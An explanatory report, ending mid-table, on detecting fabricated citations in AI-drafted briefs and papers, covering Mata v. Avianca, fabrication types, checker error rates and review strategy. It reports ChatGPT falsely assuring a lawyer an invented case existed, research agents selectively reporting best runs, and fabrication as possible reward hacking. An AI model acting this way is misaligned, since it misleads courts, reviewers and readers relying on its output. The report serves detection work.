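# Detecting fabricated citations and reasoning in AI-drafted documents when reviewers cannot check everything

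## What gets fabricated, and who is supposed to catch it

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help people draft court briefs, scientific papers, dissertations and consulting reports. Some drafts contain fabricated citations, which are references to sources that do not exist. Others misstate real sources, or give reasons that do not support their conclusions. Judges, law clerks, opposing lawyers, editors and peer reviewers are supposed to catch these problems, but they rarely have time to look up everything. They have two basic checks. An existence check tests whether the cited source exists and whether its bibliographic details agree. A support check tests whether the source's text backs the quotation or claim attached to it. The support check takes much longer because somebody has to open the source and read it.

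*Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal trial court in Manhattan, made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed an answer that relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, at volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter. ChatGPT had made it up. One search could have shown that the citation was wrong, since that page belongs to a different case from a different court. Showing that the decision did not exist at all took more evidence, which Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) listed in his *Order to Show Cause*. The decision was in neither Westlaw nor Lexis, the two big American legal databases, and its docket number belonged to another case. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk also confirmed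 that no party called Varghese had appeared there since 2010, when the court's electronic filing system began.

Castel's later *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records that Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, had looked for the full text of *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept quiet. He assumed the case was unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

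### The kinds of fabrication

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) sorts fabricated references into three levels by the check each one needs: sources that do not exist, references with corrupted details, and real sources that do not support the claim. The scheme is sensible, but it needs more levels to cover court filings and AI-written research.

Citations to sources that don't exist are usually the easiest to expose, but realistic ones can be among the hardest. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with a nonexistent article on avatars in virtual environments and gives a volume, page numbers and a DOI (the permanent identifier of a published article). The names alone should have prompted a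 search. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test set for citation checkers, ranks error types by the effort a human needs to verify them and puts realistic but entirely invented citations in the hardest tier. Even when a search finds nothing, the source may exist but be missing from the index.

A chimeric reference is a fabricated citation that includes some details from real works but matches no real work. Another NeurIPS paper cited "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" and credited it to nine power-systems researchers, with Mario Paolone listed first. The nine did write a paper together in 2020, but the citation's title, volume, issue and page numbers are wrong. A reviewer who recognises the names, or who checks only authors and year, will probably accept it.

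Sometimes a citation pairs the name of one real source with the identifier of another. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025), the plaintiff's attorney cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, with a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. The example comes from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's Princeton study of legal citation errors, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). Ansari points out that a working identifier can mislead reviewers, who may click the link, see a real document and stop checking.

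The remaining citation errors pass a check that the source exists. The mildest is a wrong page number. The Princeton researchers planted one by changing a citation to a real opinion from page 514 to page 511. Catching it requires a copy that shows the original page breaks, which public data often lack. Catching an altered quotation requires searching the full text for the quoted words. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (2025), the plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court on "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct", but those words do not appear in the cited decision.

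A misrepresented source is real and correctly identified, but does not say what the document claims. A brief in *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025) cited a Pennsylvania defamation case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the opinion does not address the point. Distortions can be much slighter. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine kinds, including reversed findings, claims only partly supported by the source, and a finding about Twitter presented as one about all social media. People made such mistakes long before chatbots. A 2015 review cited in that paper put the total rate of quotation errors in medical papers at 25.4 percent, so a misrepresented source alone is weak evidence that a machine wrote the text.

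An invented fact or figure may carry no citation. ChatGPT also produced an opinion for Mata's lawyers called *Miller v. United Airlines*, which mentions a bankruptcy petition that United supposedly filed on December 4, 1992. Castel found no public record of one around that date. Numbers in AI-written research go wrong in a less obvious way. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents, programs that run experiments and write them up. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who searches the files for such a number will find it and wrongly approve it.

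The hardest fabrication to catch is the spurious justification, a stated reason that does not support the conclusion, or that describes work or grounds other than the real basis for it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which research agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result on each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Once the investigator removed the out-of-scope selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Every reference in such a paper could be correct, and the problem would show only in the record of the runs, which most readers never see.

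### Why language models produce them

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) says this objective favours fluent and plausible output over accurate output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors follow even if the training text contains none. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but there is no pattern from which to learn a stranger's birthday. The error rate on facts like birthdays should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. The volume and page number of a little-cited case seem to be the same sort of fact.

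Evidence on generated references fits this account. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that the references models reproduce most consistently are famous papers. It also reports that the fabricated share rises from 27.61 percent for generated references dated 2000 to 98.75 percent for those dated 2025.

Models invent citations rather than leave them out partly because of how they are graded. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well also tune it to guess. Requests for citations also contribute. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that none of 3,030 answers contained a formal citation when the prompt had not asked for one. In *Mata*, Schwartz's prompts included "show me more cases", and the model produced more.

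Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested how asking for citations affects fabrication in twelve versions of openly available models. Some had completed only the first stage of training, while others had also received the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the assistants but not in the other models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. The later training may reward answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. Naboulsi calls this explanation possible but unproven, since models that were simply following instructions would produce the same results.

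Models also fabricate citations by completing partial references, and the fake *Varghese* opinion contains two examples. It cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237, but the real Supreme Court decision of that name is at 516 U.S. 217. It cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* at 330 B.R. 466, but the real appeals decision is at 330 F.3d 111. Both citations have the right name and volume number, followed by a plausible but wrong reporter and page number.

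Search tools reduce invented references much more than they reduce misreadings of real sources. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked two leading models of the time research questions, with and without web search, and checked both the reference and the content of each claim.

| Model | Claims with a faulty reference, without → with search | Claims the source did not support, without → with search |
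|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Part of the trouble was that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. More searching does not solve the problem either. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had fourteen models write web-research reports. The leading models' links worked more than 94 percent of the time, but the linked page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. When they let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, its share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that even a model connected to a database can still corrupt the bibliographic details while it handles the results. All these models now have successors, and the exact rates have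 surely changed.

### Who checks, and with what

In court, whoever signs a filing is the first person responsible for checking it. Federal Rule 11 makes the signer certify that the legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court went further and required verification that the authorities in filings exist and are cited accurately, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If the signer doesn't check, the job falls to the opposing lawyers. They have the strongest motive to look and usually a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, but their client pays for the hours. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers were the first to report that they could not find most of the cases.

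Law clerks, who research for judges, can search the same databases. Only a judge can order a party to produce copies of the decisions or ask another court's clerk to search its records. Self-represented litigants are in the worst position. Liu and colleagues at Princeton note that these litigants lack the commercial databases and often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. This must also make it harder for them to catch an invented case in the other side's brief.

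Scientific publishing has no opposing party. Peer reviewers can look up references in free indexes such as Crossref and Google Scholar, but their job is to judge the research, and they seldom have the logs or intermediate files behind the numbers. Three to five experts read each of the NeurIPS papers that Ansari studied. Editors and conference organisers can run software over every submission, and they can desk-reject a paper, meaning reject it on their own authority, independently of the reviewers' verdict. Moderators of preprint servers, which post manuscripts before peer review, screen each one only briefly. Errors they miss can spread to other papers. Ansari traced one fabricated NeurIPS reference to the first version of an unrelated preprint, whose later versions had corrected it, and suspects that a model picked it up from there.

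Inventing a source takes one prompt, but anyone trying to refute it has to show that it doesn't exist anywhere, and no single index covers every place it could be. For an experiment that needed questions with no possible source, Naboulsi searched four databases for each candidate title, allowing for small spelling differences, then checked whether the closest matches were similar in meaning. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts references into existing, fabricated and unresolved because some cannot be settled either way. Asking the chatbot is not a reliable check. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

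A single fabricated opinion can also create more citations to check. Castel checked twelve authorities cited in *Varghese*. Six did not exist as cited, and the other six were real decisions that lacked the quoted words or did not support the point. He attached the fake opinion to his order as a warning, which led both Westlaw and Lexis to include its full text until the publishers removed it within days, according to the UNC Law Library. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes even longer. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims by hand for Fan and colleagues, because they had to understand each paper first.

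### Four measures of a checker

Because nobody can check everything this way, reviewers lean on software or on quick human screening, and both make mistakes in two directions. Four measures describe them. Suppose that a checker examines 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated (the counts are made up for illustration):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
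| Genuine | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items, before any checking, that are fabricated, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of fabrications that the checker flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that the checker wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabricated, here 18 of 67, or about 27 percent.

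Each of these numbers depends on what counts as a fabrication. One reference in Ansari's collection names a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds another person, and gives the wrong conference and year. Ansari counts this as a fabrication, but a lenient editor might call it sloppy. Kim and colleagues found that reclassifying inaccurate citations of real works changes which checker ranks first. Conferences have not agreed on a definition of fabrication.

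## The arithmetic of checking when most items go unchecked

Precision determines how much work a checker leaves for people, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the software. Write p for prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Out of N references, Np are fabricated, and the checker flags Npd of those. It also flags N(1 − p)f of the genuine ones. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

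precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that a reference is fabricated are p to 1 − p, and a flag multiplies them by d/f.

Kim and colleagues measured d and f for a range of checkers, including three language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6 percent of the fabricated references and 5.0 percent of the genuine ones, so its flags multiply the odds of fabrication by about 9.5. If 2 percent of references are fabricated, about 16 percent of its flags are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 91.6 percent of the fabricated references and 16.1 percent of the genuine ones, so about 10 percent of its flags would be correct at the same fabrication rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91.1 percent of the fabricated references but also 70.2 percent of the genuine ones. Its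 flags multiply the odds by only 1.3, and 2.6 percent of them would be correct, hardly better than picking references at random.

The true prevalence could easily be lower than 2 percent. Audits usually count papers with at least one fabricated citation, and Kim and colleagues point out that the share of such papers is well above the share of references that are fabricated. At a prevalence of 0.2 percent, precision falls to 1.9 percent for Gemini, 1.1 percent for Sonnet and 0.3 percent for DeepSeek.

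To turn this into hours, suppose a conference receives 5,000 papers with 40 references each, or 200,000 in total, and a person needs five minutes to resolve each flagged reference.

| Checker | Prevalence | Fabrications flagged | Genuine references flagged | Hours to settle all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 1,904 of 4,000 | 9,800 | 980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 3,664 of 4,000 | 31,556 | 2,940 |
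| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2% | 3,644 of 4,000 | 137,592 | 11,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 190 of 400 | 9,980 | 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 366 of 400 | 32,136 | 2,710 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.2% | 364 of 400 | 140,119 | 11,710 |

Looking up all 200,000 references by hand would take about 16,700 hours. Running Sonnet first cuts that to 2,940 hours, which is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, or 12 minutes per review if each paper gets three reviews. If fabrications were a tenth as common, reviewers would find only a tenth as many but work almost as many hours, because they spend nearly all their time checking real references that Sonnet flagged by mistake.

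The most precise checker isn't necessarily the best choice. At 2 percent prevalence, switching from Gemini to Sonnet takes about 1,960 more hours and catches 1,760 more fabrications, or roughly 67 minutes per extra catch. At 0.2 percent, each extra catch takes more than ten hours. Kim and colleagues recommend favouring detection when a miss would have very serious consequences or when reviewers can absorb the false alarms, and they name DeepSeek-V3.2 as one option. That example is hard to defend on their own numbers, since Sonnet caught slightly more fabrications than DeepSeek with less than a quarter of the false flags.

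A database lookup can also reduce the number of references that need checking by hand. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1 percent of references against an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. At that rate, 9,800 of the conference's references would remain, which would take about 820 hours to check. Many of them would be genuine. When the researchers inspected unmatched references by hand, they found that genuine ones had usually gone unmatched because they were not academic sources or the software had misread their titles.

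### What a spot check finds

A reviewer without software can pick a few references and look them up. If a paper has 40 references, two of them fabricated, and the reviewer checks 5 at random, the reviewer misses both fabrications only if they are among the 35 left unchecked. The chance of that is 35/40 × 34/39, or 76 percent, so the reviewer finds at least one fabrication 24 percent of the time. Checking 20 raises the chance of finding at least one to 76 percent. To reach 95 percent, the reviewer has to check 31 of the 40.

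Even these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fabrication on looking it up. *AS 2315*, the standard for sampling in financial audits from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), calls the danger of an unrepresentative sample "sampling risk" and puts other failures under "nonsampling risk". An auditor who examines every item can still use the wrong procedure or fail to recognise an error.

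The results change a lot when fabrications cluster. For example, 100 papers with 40 references each could contain 200 fabrications in total, either as two in every paper or as 20 in each of ten papers, with the other 90 clean. A reviewer checks 5 references in every paper and, if any is fabricated, checks the rest of that paper's references.

| | Two in every paper | Twenty in each of ten papers |
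|---|---|---|
| Affected papers that the spot check exposes | 24 of 100 | 9.8 of 10 |
| Further checks in the exposed papers | 830 | 342 |
| Fabrications found in the end | 47 of 200 | 195 of 200 |

So clustering makes light spot checks much more useful, provided that the reviewer spreads them across papers. Checking two references in each of the 100 papers takes 200 checks and would expose 7.6 of the ten bad papers on average. Using the same 200 checks on every reference in five papers would find 0.5 bad papers on average, and more often than not would find none.

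Clustering also means that finding one fabrication should change how the reviewer treats the rest of the document. In the clustered example, a reference picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being fabricated. Once the reviewer confirms one fabrication, the chance for each remaining reference in that paper is 19 in 39, or 49 percent. The chance that a flag from Sonnet is correct rises from 23 percent to 84 percent, if its errors on different references are independent. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, auditors should revise their view of the risks, and consider changing their other tests, when a sample contains more errors than they planned for. Discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a wider rethink than discovering an honest error.

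### Which items to check first

Random choice treats all references alike, but a reviewer usually knows that some matter more than others. *Discrete Sequential Search* (Black, 1965) gives a rule for a related problem, in which an object is hidden in one of several regions. Each look takes effort and may miss the object even in the right region. To minimize the expected total effort, the searcher should divide each region's chance of yielding the object on the next look, given the failures so far, by the effort of looking there, and always choose the region with the highest result.

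Black's proof needs only a graph, with the total cost so far along the bottom and the probability of having found the object up the side. Each look adds a triangle as wide as its cost and as tall as the probability it adds. The expected cost of the search is the area of the triangles plus the area above them. Sensible plans differ only in the order of the triangles, so only the area above them can change, and putting the steepest triangles first minimizes it.

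A document can hide many fabrications, and some do more damage than others. The reviewer's version of the rule therefore needs a term for harm:

priority = (probability of fabrication × harm if missed) / cost of checking

If each check takes only a small part of the available time, reviewers prevent more harm per minute by replacing low-priority checks with high-priority ones.

In this example, a legal brief cites 21 cases, but its argument depends on only one of them. The numbers below are invented, and harm is scored on an arbitrary scale where losing that case counts as 100.

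| Check | Chance of a problem | Harm if missed | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the main case exist? | 1% | 100 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Does the main case support the argument? | 5% | 100 | 30 | 0.17 |
| Does a given decorative case exist? | 5% | 2 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Does a given decorative case support its point? | 10% | 2 | 30 | 0.007 |

A law clerk with one hour should spend the first 33 minutes looking up the main case and reading it in full, then use the remaining 27 to look up nine of the citations the argument doesn't depend on. The reading should come first even though it takes ten times as long as a lookup. Looking up all 21 citations without reading any would take about the same hour, and would miss a real case that says the opposite of what the brief claims.

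A software flag changes the probability in this formula but shouldn't replace the formula. With Sonnet's error rates and a prevalence of 2 percent, a flagged reference has a 10 percent chance of being fabricated and an unflagged one about 0.2 percent, so the flagged reference is roughly fifty times as likely to be fabricated. In the example, the main case also matters fifty times as much as a decorative one. An unflagged main case therefore deserves about the same priority as a flagged decorative case, but a clerk who checks only flagged references will never get to it.

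The rule's weak point is its inputs, because harm is a judgement and treating each item separately ignores what checking one item can tell a reviewer about another. If a decorative case is invented, the main case becomes more suspect, so it is worth looking up one or two decorative cases early. Auditors following the PCAOB standard use a cruder method. They individually examine any item that is too risky to leave to a sample, and sample the rest.

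### Four strategies and the authors who defeat them

Reviewers can run software over everything, audit a random sample, choose what to check by risk, or make authors do more of the checking. How well each method works depends on whether the author is careless or strategic. Careless authors submit whatever the model wrote without thinking about the checks, while strategic authors know what the checks are and work around them.

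**Software on everything** depends on nearly complete databases and on somebody having time to settle the flags. It works well for catching nonexistent sources cited by careless authors, but an existence check will not catch sources they misread. A strategic author can run the same software before submitting and replace each flagged reference with a real one that doesn't support the claim either. Full coverage also takes a lot of computation when the software has to search. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 needed 15.3 steps on average for short excerpts with a median of two case citations. The longest brief they collected had over 1,000 citations.

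False flags can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who checks whether a state is keeping an arms-control treaty. Suppose the state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a detected one. If the inspector never raises a false alarm, the state will comply once the chance of detection exceeds 10 percent. Now suppose 16 percent of honest parties face a false alarm and lose 5 from it. This lowers the expected payoff from honesty, so the detection rate needed for compliance rises to 18 percent. A false flag does an author little harm if an editor quietly resolves it, but serious harm if the conference rejects the paper without asking.

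Random audits assume that the reviewer can punish what they find. Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on public transport. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, and one who doesn't pays, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection. The two amounts are equal when the chance of inspection is the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, the inspectors should check one passenger in twenty. Some passengers still cheat at that rate, because if none did, the inspectors would have no financial reason to keep checking.

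Fabricated citations are harder to deter than fare-dodging, because careless authors do not know whether their drafts contain any. Suppose skipping verification saves an author two hours and the penalty for getting caught is equivalent to losing 100. If every audit of an unverified draft led to the penalty, auditing 2 percent of papers would be enough to deter skipping. But if only one unverified draft in five contains fabrications, and the five-reference spot check has a 24 percent chance of finding a fabrication in such a draft, the average penalty per audit falls to 100 × 0.2 × 0.24, or 4.8 hours. The reviewer then has to audit 42 percent of papers. Audits also deter only authors who know about them and know that chatbots invent sources.

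Audits might still work slowly, by changing which habits survive. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated a research world in which labs that publish more produce more successor labs with the same habits. Without audits, all but 0.2 percent of the simulations spiralled towards the highest possible rate of false findings. The simulated audits removed labs with many false findings and were assumed to make related labs more careful. It is unclear whether real authors would react this way.

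A strategic author tries to predict the audits. Avenhaus reports complaints in Munich in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of fare inspectors, and attributes the shortfall partly to habitual fare-dodgers who recognised the inspectors. Authors can also exploit a fixed number of audits by counting them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies this problem for an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods. With one inspection for ten periods and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/11, then in the second with probability 1/10 if the inspection is still unused, and so on. Committing to such a schedule can keep the other side honest, but only while inspections remain. An editor with a yearly audit budget should therefore not let authors learn when it has run out.

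**Risk-based selection** applies the ranking rule and assumes that the reviewer's warning signs track fabrication. It catches careless authors who leave obvious signs, such as placeholder names. Strategic authors can remove the signs or put their fabrications where reviewers are unlikely to look. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, prove that some error is unavoidable when a listener can check only one of two claims. In their example, an employer wants to hire only people who did well in both of two earlier jobs, but has time to interview just one former employer. An applicant who did well in only one job can claim to have done well in both, and gets hired if the employer happens to check the good one. To prevent that, the employer would have to turn away some fully qualified people. Under any hiring rule, the chances of error for the three kinds of applicant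 (good in both jobs, only in the first, only in the second) add up to at least one. A judge who can read only one of the two cases an argument needs faces the same problem.

Choosing at random which claim to check sometimes beats every fixed rule. For example, a judge may have to decide whether two witnesses contradict each other but be able to investigate only one. If there are three or more possible versions of events, a coin toss leads to fewer mistakes than any predictable choice. The PCAOB standard likewise requires that every item subject to sampling have some chance of selection. Reviewers can check all the crucial sources and then draw a few of the rest at random, so that every source has some chance of being checked.

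**Moving the burden to the author** means requiring the author to supply links, copies of the sources, or a signed certificate that somebody has checked them. Links and copies make checking faster. If a copy with the relevant passage marked cuts a support check from 30 minutes to 10, the priority of that check triples. Letting the author choose the evidence can also help. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a speaker who must show that two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks one number errs a quarter of the time. A listener who asks the speaker to point to a number of at least two-thirds, and checks it, errs only a sixth of the time.

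All of this assumes that the evidence is hard to fake. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes a speaker who can choose only from statements that the true state of affairs makes available. A chatbot isn't limited in this way, and in *Mata*, ChatGPT supplied whole opinions for cases it had invented. Copies of cited sources therefore help most when the reviewer gets them from a database or checks them against one. Links have a similar weakness, since a working link may lead to an unrelated document.

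A certificate adds no evidence of its own, because a careless author can sign one without checking. Surveys are a poor guide to how many would, since respondents can easily claim to be careful. In the survey behind *GhostCite*, 58 of 75 respondents said they always verify an AI-supplied reference that looks perfect. Two said that when an AI tool supplies a citation with a broken link or DOI, they keep the citation and remove the DOI. But a certificate can make the penalty heavier, because the author can no longer plead ignorance. In Avenhaus's formula, a heavier penalty lowers the share of documents the reviewer must audit, but never to zero.

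Strategic authors can also respond to easier checking by giving reviewers less to check. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender whose message goes to many receivers, each of whom can spend effort to verify it. As verification gets easier, the sender's best strategy is to reveal less. The model isn't about citations, but an author could similarly drop quotations and page numbers and cite whole books for vague claims. Reviewers can refuse to accept such citations. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), a case that Liu and colleagues describe, an Ohio federal court warned that it would disregard case citations without pinpoint page references.

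### Why better models can mean more checking

Checking becomes easier when models fabricate less, if everything else stays the same. But the amount of work depends on the number of citations, and easier drafting can raise that number. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a year with ten citations each, and 6 percent of the citations are fabricated. Some years later the rate is 2 percent, but the court receives 3,000 briefs a year with twenty citations each. The number of citations to check has risen from 10,000 to 60,000, and the number of fabricated ones from 600 to 1,200.

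| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to check | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Fabricated citations | 600 | 1,200 |
| Hours to check all, at five minutes each | 833 | 5,000 |
| Precision of a checker with Sonnet's error rates | 27% | 10% |

The fabrication rate per citation has fallen by two-thirds, but the number of fabrications has doubled and checking takes six times as long. Software also helps less, because a citation it flags is now less likely to be fabricated. The number of fabrications grows whenever the number of citations rises by a larger factor than the rate falls.

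Liu and colleagues argue that American courts face this problem, and connect it to the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use by making coal worth burning for more purposes. The legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang applies the idea to legal drafting, where AI lowers the cost of each document and so encourages people to file more.

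Some parts of the argument have better evidence than others. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default models. The share of fabricated citations fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent with the early GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases, which take longer to verify. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. However, the researchers predicted the total number of filings and did not measure it. The number of filings caught with fabricated citations is growing, but that count also depends on how hard people look.

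Reviewers can avoid the extra work by checking a smaller share. Under the ranking rule, they should do this if fabrication becomes rarer while the harm it causes and the effort of checking stay the same. In the example, the court used to find all 600 fabrications in 833 hours. If it kept to those hours and chose citations at random, it would now check one in six and find about 200 of the 1,200 fabrications.

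## Tests of software that checks whether a source exists

Software that checks whether a source exists has to find the reference in the document, split it into fields, search several databases, compare the results with the citation and decide what to do when the databases disagree. An error at any of these steps can make a real source look fabricated or let an invented one through.

### How the check works and where it goes wrong

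*HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free program that runs on an ordinary laptop. The program first extracts the references from a PDF by finding the reference list, splitting it into separate references and rejoining those that run over a line or page break. If it splits the list in the wrong place, it searches for half a title, or for two references run together, and finds nothing. Extraction is the slowest step, taking 6.2 of the 7.2 seconds that the program needed per paper on a MacBook Pro.

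Next, the software parses each reference, labelling parts such as the author, title, year and venue. Citation styles vary so much that fixed rules often fail, and a parser that mistakes the journal's name for part of the title will spoil the search. Some checkers use a language model for this step. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one such checker, which runs on the website AtomGPT. Out of 100 references, the checker extracted authors from 78 and a venue from only 44. They warn that it can parse the same reference differently on two runs.

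The third step is to search the databases, where the main problem is coverage. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of the preprint server arXiv, the computer science index DBLP and an archive of computational linguistics papers. This keeps confidential manuscripts off the internet, but a genuine article from another field, such as history, will probably look fabricated. Kim and colleagues report that larger indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar take weeks to months to add new preprints. arXiv lists preprints immediately but does not cover the versions that conferences later publish. When the researchers turned a collection of ChatGPT's references into a test, they left out books, chapters and websites, about 32 percent of the collection, because the databases could not resolve them.

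A search can also fail to run. During the same researchers' tests, Semantic Scholar rejected their access key, and OpenAlex had begun requiring a key in early 2026. Software that treats a failed search as one that found nothing will flag real papers whenever a database is down.

The fourth step compares the citation with the closest record. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, use a common measure of how similar two titles are:

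similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other) / (length of the longer title)

HalluCiteChecker accepts a cited title if its similarity to a real title is 0.9 or above. Changing "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want" takes four single-character edits in a 25-character title, so the similarity is 0.84 and the program flags the citation. The same number of edits in an 80-character title would give 0.95, and the program would accept the false title. It can also flag a genuine citation that leaves out a long subtitle, because the omission lowers the similarity.

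Comparing authors catches many fabrications that a title search misses. The AtomGPT checker gives the title 60 percent of the score, the authors 25 percent and the venue 15 percent, and it labels a reference "verified" if it scores at least 80 out of 100. If it cannot extract a field, it uses the title's score instead. Two fabricated references had a perfect title match, one-third of their authors in common with a real paper, and no extractable venue, so each passed with 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3. Neralla and colleagues conclude that the weights are badly matched to the evidence. The fabrications in their test scored 62 on average for the title but only 8 for the authors.

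Finally, the software has to settle disagreements. Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the same titles and changed only the rule for combining the answers:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any index lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

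The last rule misses three-quarters of the fabrications because many of them attach a real title to the wrong authors or venue. It works much better with a second rule that flags a citation when its details conflict with the record. The researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, combines the two rules and detects 82.0 percent of fabrications, with a false positive rate of 5.1 percent.

A fabricated reference with a real identifier can pass a software check as easily as a reviewer's check. Khajavi and colleagues have a second language model re-examine the match when an identifier leads to a paper with a very different title.

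### What HALLMARK tested

The error rates in the previous section's arithmetic come from HALLMARK, which first appeared in July 2026 and has since been revised. It contains 2,526 references, 1,036 genuine and 1,490 fabricated. Nearly all the genuine ones are papers from five large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Most of the fabrications are real references that the researchers altered. Language models wrote others, and 108 came from documented incidents.

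The fabrications fall into 14 types. Those that are easy to catch include dead DOIs, placeholder authors and dates in the future. Those that are harder to catch include a real paper with another paper's authors, a title that is wrong by a word or two, and a realistic paper that does not exist. The researchers included three of the types, such as an author list with the middle names missing, to stress the checkers. They could not trace these three to any documented incident.

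It was hard to establish that a paper didn't exist even when building the test. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to invent papers, then discarded about 12 percent because they closely resembled real ones. A later audit found 27 real papers labelled as fabrications in the main portion of the test. Language models had written 23 of the 27 references, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27 as fabricated.

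The main comparison covers thirteen tools that the researchers did not develop alongside the test. One only checks whether the DOI works. The other twelve are language models that judge each reference from memory. The table shows results on the main portion of 1,119 references, and false positive rates on a separate set of 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. The main runs date from May 5, 2026, except the two marked September.

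| Tool | Detection rate | False positive rate | False positive rate, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 59.5% |
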